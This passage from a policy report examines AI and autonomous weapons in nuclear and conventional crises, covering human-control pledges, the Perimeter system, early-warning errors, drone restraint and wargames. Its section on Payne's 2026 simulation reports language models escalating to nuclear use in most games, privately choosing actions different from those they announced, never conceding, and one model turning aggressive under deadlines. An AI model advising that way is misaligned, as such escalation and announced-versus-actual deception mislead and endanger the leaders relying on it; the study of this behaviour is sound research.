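China accepted a narrower formula in November 2024, when President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point, Dawn reported. The leaders signed nothing, so the understanding consists of the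 two governments' summaries.

The formula covers only the decision itself. According to GZERO Media, 60 of about 100 countries at a summit on military AI earlier that year adopted a blueprint with the broader "all actions" wording, but China did not. China may have preferred the narrower wording because it leaves more freedom to automate warning and analysis. It may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

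American law contains a related clause, section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes it as stating a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress enacted the clause, but it may not create an enforceable duty. The quoted policy uses the word "should", and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the clause's title as "Sense of Congress", a label that legislators normally use for non-binding opinions.

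The clause is meant to stop a machine from launching weapons without a presidential order, but it does much less to stop a president from giving that order because of a machine's mistake. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the clause, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the clause allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The Senate committee's proposal is firmer on the decision itself, since it would ban AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

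### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, computers and radio links that carries warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Mexico introduced the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands that human control and oversight of these systems continue. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

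The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained. The resolution is not legally binding (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

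Three of the opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, had already promised most of what the Assembly was demanding. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), they said that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and in the same paragraph they restated their pledge word for word. The restatement shows that the Trump administration still held to the 2022 policy in October 2025.

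Their complaint is partly fair. The preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and its verification, not for improving early warning. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also thought the text could have explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. But omitting some benefits is a weak reason to vote against a demand that a government says it already meets. The three governments may also have disliked setting a precedent for the Assembly to supervise how they run their nuclear forces. The United States was opposing UN texts on military AI more generally that autumn. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States rejected a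 broader text as a step towards a "global governance regime".

Other governments had different reasons. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the debate premature until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the matter among themselves. Pakistan found the text too narrow because AI could create nuclear risks outside the command network. It also objected that the text ignored differences in how states run these networks and how much they disclose. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to try to win over nuclear-armed states, which still refused to support it.

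The Assembly also took note of affirmations by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and urged others to make similar ones. It cited no such affirmation by Russia, which has the best-known system for automating part of a nuclear response.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the early 1980s because its leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. The most detailed public account is *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the American journalist David Hoffman. He relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet missile forces who had worked on the system. By that account, Perimeter works as follows:

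1. In a crisis, the political or military leadership switches the system on, which gives advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the leadership still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
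5. The officers fire command rockets, which fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

According to Hoffman, Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, a true "dead hand", but the leadership rejected it. The Soviet Union tested the command rockets in November 1984 and put the system on duty soon afterwards. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. There is little reliable public information about what Russia has changed since, including whether the officers still have the same role. Some popular accounts describe the system as fully automatic without enough evidence.

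If Hoffman is right, Perimeter satisfies the formula that Biden and Xi used, because people switch it on and other people fire the rockets. But the bunker crew might not exercise much judgment, since they would have only a few indicators, no superior to ask and standing permission to launch. Their ability to refuse has some value, but they would know even less about the situation than the Patriot crews did in 2003.

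Yarynich saw Perimeter as a source of restraint. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may launch at once for fear of dying before giving the order. With Perimeter on, the leader can wait, because retaliation will follow even if the warning is true. This is a good argument about the leader's incentives, but the system replaces the danger of a hasty launch with the danger that a lost connection coincides with a misread explosion while it is switched on.

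Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. A rival may doubt that a president would order a strike that invites the destruction of their own cities, but a machine that already has its orders would not need the president to make that decision. Governments that make the pledges therefore give up something of possible military value. The Soviet Union gave up this benefit by keeping Perimeter secret, because an automated system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists.

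### How machines can shape a decision that a person makes

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who defend human control of nuclear weapons usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when satellites signalled an American missile launch, followed by several more. He judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and sunlight on high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

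Petrov could reach that judgment because the system's output looked crude and he knew its weaknesses. Software that combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into one confident assessment might have made fewer mistakes, but he would have had more trouble recognising a mistake when it happened. If the software had also ranked the possible responses and counted down the time left for each, he would still have made the decision, and that arrangement would have met every pledge that covers only the decision itself.

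*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several useful roles for AI in early warning. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect when a sensor begins to fail. Detecting failing sensors could be especially valuable because technical faults have caused several false nuclear alarms. Banning AI from early warning would mean losing these benefits.

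But detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means. Suppose warning software examines 1,000 rocket launches and similar events a year, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the software never misses one, about 99 alarms out of 100 will be false. These numbers are invented, but most alarms will be false whenever attacks are much rarer than errors. In a week when war seemed likely, the same alarm would be much more likely to be real. An officer therefore needs to know the political situation as well as the software's accuracy, and Agahi notes that AI systems may lack this context.

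Short warning times make the problem worse. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. Once officers have confirmed the warning and allowed time to transmit an order, a leader who wants to launch before the missiles land may have ten minutes or less to decide. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France also promised a deliberate process that gives leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis. AI could save some of that time by sorting data faster, but planners could also come to believe, because of it, that a faster decision is safe.

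In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and called on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) urges governments to turn the broad principle of human authority over launches into operational safeguards.

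Such safeguards might require each warning to come from two different kinds of sensor, and software to show the raw data and the level of uncertainty beside any conclusion. A government could also forbid software from recommending a nuclear response while letting it assess whether an attack is under way. These rules would give the word "informing" in the 2022 pledge some practical meaning, but outsiders would find it hard to check compliance because no state wants to reveal how its warning system works.

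### How conventional drones could put pressure on no first use

A government can leave every nuclear decision to humans and still face more pressure to launch early. Conventional weapons could add to that pressure if they threatened the forces a country relies on to retaliate.

China, the clearest case, has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. A country can safely make such a promise if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to make the attacker regret it. By most outside estimates, China had roughly 600 warheads in early 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. It has protected them by hiding missiles in tunnels, moving launchers by road and putting some missiles on submarines.

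Autonomous weapons could strain this arrangement in stages:

1. A rival builds large numbers of drones that can search for submarines or mobile launchers, perhaps for use against conventional forces.
2. Chinese planners cannot see how well the drones' software works, so they allow for the possibility that it works very well.
3. They begin to doubt that enough missiles would survive an attack.
4. They expand the arsenal, put missiles on higher alert, or prepare to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands.
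5. In a crisis, drones approach a submarine base or a missile garrison. Leaders must decide whether this is routine surveillance or the start of a disarming attack.

Launching on warning is formally compatible with a no-first-use pledge, because the enemy has already fired. But if the warning is false, the country starts a nuclear war while believing it is keeping its pledge. Waiting for the first explosion avoids that risk, but a government can tolerate waiting only if it trusts its weapons to survive the attack.

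Another weakness of China's no-first-use pledge is that it would forbid a nuclear reply to a conventional drone attack on the country's nuclear missiles, even as its deterrent disappeared. Chinese strategists have at times debated whether the pledge should hold in that situation. The official policy makes no exception, but an American president could not be sure that China would keep to it after losing several submarines.

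Such an attack could happen by mistake. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a drone that recognises the launcher by its shape cannot detect which one is on it. A commander might send drones to hunt missiles that threaten American ships but spare China's nuclear forces, and the drones might be unable to make that distinction. Jamming would probably cut their links over Chinese territory, so no operator could correct them. Under the Geneva description these would be autonomous weapons, because people had chosen only a class of target. None of the limits in that text deals specifically with targets whose destruction could start a nuclear war.

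China has already taken several of the steps in the fourth stage. It has built hundreds of new missile silos, and the Pentagon reports that it is developing the satellites, radars and procedures to launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike". It has also repeatedly reaffirmed no first use, including in a November 2025 white paper. American missile defences, accurate conventional missiles and China's wish for a higher standing explain much of the build-up, so it should not be attributed to drones. But it shows that a country can respond to doubts about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack without giving up its declared policy, although other countries find the larger force more threatening.

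### Whether drones could really find the weapons

Sceptics reply that the drones would not be good enough at finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar and absorbs light within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that a small sensor may have to come within a few kilometres to detect one. Better software can sort only the sounds that reach a sensor, so it would not help a drone that is out of range.

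Geometry adds to the difficulty. If each drone can detect a submarine within a radius *r*, then covering an area all at once requires at least

**number of drones = area / (π × r²)**

For a patrol area of one million square kilometres and a radius of 10 kilometres, that is about 3,200 drones. With a radius of 2 kilometres, it is about 80,000. The drones also need power, repairs and a way to report, which is difficult because radio does not travel far under water. If each of the 3,200 drones mistook a whale or a fishing boat for a submarine once every ten days, the navy would have about 320 false contacts a day to investigate.

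This is a strong reply to the idea that drones will make the oceans transparent, but it is weaker for China than for the United States. A rival that can wait where submarines leave port does not have to search a whole sea. China's missile submarines use few bases, the best known on Hainan island, and Western analysts generally consider the submarines noisier than American ones. The US Navy has already tested the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship originally designed to follow quiet submarines for long periods. However, China's navy would not leave foreign drones undisturbed just outside its main base, and a submarine's crew can usually tell when active sonar is tracking them.

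Mobile launchers are easier to see but can move before a weapon arrives. The area in which a launcher could be grows with the square of the time since someone last saw it. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within about 35 square kilometres after five minutes, and within about 1,260 after half an hour, though roads reduce both figures. A drone circling overhead could nearly eliminate the delay, so autonomous search matters more here than a slightly better satellite. But the drone would first have to reach China's interior through its air defences and then tell real launchers from decoys. In 1991 the American-led coalition hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers intensively from the air and could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since, but China is far larger and better defended than Iraq was.

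An attacker would need a near-perfect success rate. Against 100 launchers, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would still leave a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived, if the outcomes were independent. No sensible president would start a war with that risk. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per launcher to be 90 per cent sure of destroying them all.

The sceptics are probably right that drones will not make a disarming strike attractive soon, but their argument does less to ease the defender's fears. An attacker worries that even one missile might survive, while a defender worries that too few would survive to get past missile defences. If Chinese leaders thought they needed 20 surviving launchers and could not rule out losing 90 out of 100, they would have reason to change their posture even if they expected to lose 30. A rival could ease that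 fear by keeping its drones away from submarine bases and missile garrisons, if it could show that it was doing so.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence on how AI might advise leaders in such a crisis. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, which he loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

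On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a more extreme one. It told only the side whose action had been replaced.

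Payne reports the results as percentages of each model's appearances. There were 14 of these per model, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Reached the level of battlefield nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
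| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes some higher-level actions that were only threats. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it only through simulated accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

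Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices.

In games with no fixed last turn, GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in only 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI, and that the games with a fixed last turn also used different scenarios, which may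 have contributed to the change.

The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that made concessions therefore moved closer to defeat, whatever those concessions might have achieved in a real crisis. The leaders had no voters, allies or children to lose except those described in the prompts, and one leader had a profile that specified a high tolerance for risk. The refusal to concede may be due as much to this scoring system as to the models.

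Payne did not test a real command system, and he writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A president has advisers who disagree and officers who can question an order, and can telephone the other side. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show that a human leader would have been more careful. Payne does cite an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also accepts that some of his findings lack firm statistical support because he ran only 21 games.

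The experiment is more relevant to advice than to launch authority. A model's recommendations may be cautious in an ordinary planning exercise but very different when the prompt contains a deadline, and under launch on warning a leader has minutes to decide. A defence ministry that tested the model only in exercises without deadlines could badly misjudge the advice a president would get from it.

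## Autonomous weapons and restraint in conventional crises

A nuclear crisis usually begins with something smaller, such as a patrol, a raid or a lost aircraft, and how far it goes depends on how leaders respond to it. Uncrewed weapons can make restraint easier, because no crew dies when the enemy shoots one down, but they can also make it harder, because leaders may send them on missions they would not risk a crew on.

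Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, which remove the crew from danger but leave decisions to people. Autonomous weapons both remove the crew and transfer some decisions to software, and these two changes may have opposite effects on restraint.

### Cheaper force

Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that leaders will resort to force more easily when their own soldiers are not at risk. This also applies to crises short of war. Voters and legislators have less reason to object to a raid by machines, even in a dispute that would otherwise have been left to diplomats. UNIDIR (2023) describes this effect for armed drones, but attributes it to the user's impression of lower risk. That impression may be wrong, since the country under attack can retaliate against people within its reach.

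RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each adds only a little to the incentive to attack. The dissertation also reports that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention. This is some evidence against the idea that voters will back a war once machines do the fighting, but it covers only one country and one scenario.

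In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) see another temptation in swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate their movements. Swarms could be cheap, risk none of the attacker's lives and strike from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these advantages is new, but argue that the combination would strongly favour whoever attacked first.

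### Less time for second thoughts

Speed becomes a problem when two armed forces with fast autonomous weapons face each other. Altmann and Sauer describe how a crisis might then turn into a war that neither government wants:

1. Both sides station swarms close together.
2. Each fears losing its swarm if the other fires first, so neither can wait for an officer to study the sensor data.
3. Both let software decide whether an attack has begun.
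4. A glint of sunlight, a malfunction or a sudden manoeuvre makes one system react as though it were under attack.
5. The other system detects a real attack and fires back.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had minutes to decide whether the Soviet warning system was wrong, but an exchange between two sides' autonomous weapons could be over before anyone in either capital knew about it. Neither side could test beforehand how the systems would interact, because neither has the other's software.

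Programs reacting to each other have already produced extreme results in civilian life. In 2011 two sellers' pricing algorithms raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the price and worked out that one program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price just below the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round.

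Retaliation can grow in the same way. Suppose each side's software is programmed only to match the last attack, but overestimates its size by 10 per cent. Each round of two replies then makes the attacks 1.21 times as large (1.1 × 1.1), and after ten rounds they are almost seven times as large. Leaders would have nearly three weeks to notice if each reply took a day, but only ten minutes if each took 30 seconds.

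The same arithmetic shows how software could help. If each side programmed its weapons to reply with 80 per cent of the apparent force of the last attack, each reply would be 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.88 times the size of the one before, and the exchange would die out. A machine would not exceed that limit out of anger. But both governments would have to accept replies that look weak, and the calculation no longer holds if one of them mistakes a restrained reply for the start of a larger attack.

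Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to suspend trading when prices move too fast. These helped stop the "flash crash" of May 2010. Altmann and Sauer point out that exchanges can impose circuit breakers because an authority enforces common rules on every trader, and no such authority exists between states.

There is reason to doubt that governments would let things go that far. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mostly with nuclear weapons, notes that leaders usually avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and that armed forces want systems that work. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. He observed that fighting at machine speed can make a country win faster or lose faster. A government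 that fears a quick defeat has a reason to delegate more to machines than it would like.

The danger also depends on both sides having such weapons. Altmann and Sauer do not expect the same spiral when only one side does.

### When the enemy destroys only a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, uses the contrast to introduce what he calls "remote-controlled restraint". When a state loses a drone, it has less need to weaken the enemy's forces and its leaders feel less anger, so they retaliate less.

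One pair of incidents cannot establish this, so Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played American planners who had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an allied state. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

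All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams had been going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment, but it covers only one scenario.

The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who lost the drone joked about sending Katunia a bill for it, while an Army colonel who lost the crew said "the gloves are off". Two of the three teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could have led to more fighting. Anger was only part of the explanation, since most of the discussion on all the teams was about reputation, escalation and how to prevent another attack.

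All four teams that lost a drone responded. One moved its flights away from the border, another flew a show of force, and a third put American forces on higher alert. The fourth threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again and planned to escort future drones with fighter jets. If those jets had pilots, the escorts would have put people back in danger, giving up the drone's main advantage in a crisis.

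Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

All the players were American, and few of them would make such a decision in office. The drone was also old and fairly cheap, at about $4 million. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to become less patient if it loses many drones, especially if it has few to begin with.

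Losing a crew does not make retaliation inevitable either. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States sent a large naval force to the region but did not strike. Kennedy had also held back after losing a pilot over Cuba in 1962.

#### Iran and the Global Hawk

In the best-known real case, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, on 20 June 2019. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump told reporters at the time, "We had nobody in the drone," and added that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

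However, the United States came close to a much stronger response. Trump wrote the next day that he had been ready to strike three sites and had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due. By his account, a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He had a reason to stop because the drone carried no crew, but its loss had still brought him close to striking. He also had other reasons for restraint, including his promises to keep the country out of new wars in the Middle East.

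An Iranian commander said his forces could have shot down an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard, but shot down a drone instead. If that is true, the absence of a crew made the shootdown more likely and the American response milder.

#### More incidents, each less dangerous

Whether drones help overall therefore depends on how often incidents happen as well as how states respond to them:

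**expected escalations = flights × chance of a shootdown × chance that a shootdown leads to escalation**

Suppose a state makes 100 crewed flights a year near a rival's border, the rival shoots down 1 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of shootdowns lead to escalation. That gives an average of 0.3 escalations a year. The state then switches to drones and makes 500 flights a year. The rival is less inhibited about shooting down drones and hits 4 per cent of them, but only 5 per cent of these shootdowns lead to escalation. The average rises to one escalation a year, more than three times as many, even though each shootdown is only a sixth as likely to cause one.

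The figures are invented, but there is evidence that all three factors change. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, officials and voters were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. In another wargame, he found evidence that leaders are more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's book, reports similar behavior in Europe, where NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones but intercepted three Russian fighters over Estonia in September 2025 without firing.

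Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones have made military confrontations more common without necessarily making them escalate. He calls the temptation to use drones more often a "moral hazard", and leaves open what will happen as they become more autonomous. His experiments cannot settle that question, because people decided how to respond in all of them.

### Giving up control to make a threat believable

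Governments sometimes want to make it harder for themselves to hold back. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped much of Cold War thinking about deterrence, explained that a threat may fail because carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. If a small ally loses some territory, its protector might well prefer accepting the loss to fighting a major war, and the attacker knows this. The protector can make its threat more believable by giving up the option of holding back.

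American troops in South Korea have traditionally served as a tripwire. A small force could not stop a full invasion, but Schelling wrote that "bluntly, they can die", after which no American president could easily stay out of the war. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that robots cannot serve as a tripwire. If the United States replaced its soldiers on the border with armed machines, South Korea might doubt the American commitment and build up its own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

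Leys describes how autonomous weapons could still work as a tripwire. The United States could program them to strike North Korea once enough of its troops had crossed the border, and to cut off communication with American commanders at that moment so that nobody could call off the response.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker gains 3 units of value if the protector backs down and loses 8 if there is a war. Such a device could then deter the attacker without being certain to respond, because the attacker will hold back if it thinks the chance of an automatic response is above 3/11, or about 27 per cent.

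Suppose the protector would lose 2 units if the territory fell and 10 units in a war, and that without the device there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year. Without the device, the protector's expected loss is 0.2 units a year. If the device deters every attack but sometimes starts a war by mistake, it is worth having only if such wars happen less than once in 50 years on average. Leys mentions a computer glitch or a large military exercise as possible triggers for a mistaken war, and nobody could test the device well enough to be confident that it met that standard.

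Schelling's argument conflicts here with a pledge of human control. The threat is stronger if people cannot stop the weapon after it has started, because the enemy cannot hope that they will. But the state has then broken any promise to keep the weapon under human supervision. A government could reply that people exercised their judgement when they set the conditions. The United States might accept that argument, but Ireland's proposal in Geneva would rule the weapon out, because it requires that people be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation.

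Software is also a poor way to give up control, because an enemy can see soldiers at a border but cannot see whether a program contains a hidden recall command. The government that owns the program has a strong incentive to include one and deny it. If the enemy suspects this, the program adds the risk of an accident but does little to strengthen the threat.

Schelling also held that a threat works only with a credible assurance that the other side will be safe if it complies. Leys describes a hypothetical war in which American submersibles have orders to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting destroys the satellites that link them to their commanders. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but one submersible sinks a cruiser during the peace talks and China walks out. A state that cannot recall its weapons may be unable to keep a promise to stop fighting.

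### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published a wargame in 2020 that examined whether a crisis would escalate at machine speed if decisions were made that fast. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous weapons.

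The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves in December 2020:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system.
2. Japan and the United States held naval exercises and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
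3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some uncrewed ones.
6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
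7. China fired a large number of missiles at the allied fleet, killing and injuring people aboard. The allies withdrew, and China declared victory.

Wong recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, but it also shows the limits of the restraint he observed. The attacks on the cargo ship and aircraft led China's opponents to sink a submarine with people aboard, though China may have thought it could safely attack machines.

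RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is hard to see in the published sequence of events, where the sinking of the submarine looks like a deliberate decision by people who had run out of patience. The clearest effect of AI was the confusion it caused by ordering a blockade that the other side could not interpret. A deterrent signal fails if the other side does not understand it, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that a state wants to de-escalate.

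In the game, the players also changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve, but this did not impress China. The tactic is a milder version of the automatic response in Korea. A government that switches its missile defences to automatic raises the risk of an accident for both sides and hopes that the enemy will back away first. Schelling called this kind of move a threat that leaves something to chance.

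According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND thought escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as was mostly the case for the United States and Japan. RAND thought it most likely when machines make the decisions and people are within range, as in China's case. This sensible hypothesis implies that removing crews should lower the risk of escalation, while removing human judgement should raise it. But the allies' more cautious approach left them reacting to China's moves, so a government may not want to adopt it alone.

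The game cannot prove the hypothesis, because RAND's account describes one scenario and no comparison game in which everyone had ordinary weapons. Different players might also have acted differently. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*, used AI players for a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are an unusually useful case because they have had repeated crises over similar issues while their weapons changed. Both have had nuclear weapons throughout. They also disagree about whether the world needs a treaty on autonomous weapons.

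#### India's restraint from 1999 to 2008

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir. India attacked them with infantry and aircraft but ordered its air force not to cross the line. India kept that order in place even after losing two fighters and a helicopter in the first days of the air campaign.

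After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilised about half a million troops and kept them near the border for ten months without invading. In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India again decided not to strike. Shivshankar Menon, then the country's top diplomat, later wrote that he had at first favoured visible retaliation but came to think restraint had served India better, partly because it kept international attention on Pakistan.

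Analysts call this pattern strategic restraint, but it was a practice, not a doctrine in the sense used here. India never promised to refrain from retaliating, so Pakistan could not rely on its restraint. India may also have held back partly because it lacked good options. In 2001 its army took about three weeks to move into position, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and other governments time to intervene. Indian officers responded by planning for smaller, faster attacks.

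Two shootdowns from this period partly support Lin-Greenberg's theory. In August 1999 India shot down a Pakistani naval patrol aircraft, killing 16 people. Pakistan fired a missile at Indian aircraft near the wreckage the next day, and later sued India at the International Court of Justice. In June 2002, with both armies still mobilised, Pakistan shot down an Indian surveillance drone near Lahore, and India did not retaliate. India responded less forcefully to losing a drone than Pakistan did to losing 16 people, but neither shootdown led to war.

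#### How the practice changed

India began to retaliate openly in September 2016. After militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri, Indian special forces raided positions across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied that the raid had taken place, so it did not have to respond.

In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan responded the next day with air strikes, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. According to later accounts, India threatened to use missiles if he was harmed. Pakistan released him within three days, and the crisis eased. His capture made the crisis more dangerous for a time, but releasing him gave Pakistan a way to end it that it would not have had after shooting down a drone.

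The change began before drones played much part in it. Public anger at repeated attacks, a government that had promised a tougher response, and better precision weapons probably explain more of it than drones do. India also learned from each crisis that it could strike without starting a nuclear war, and that lesson could lead a later government to take too great a risk.

India and Pakistan showed that they could still exercise restraint after an accident in March 2022. During maintenance, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was unarmed and hit nobody. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, and India admitted the mistake two days later and eventually dismissed three officers.

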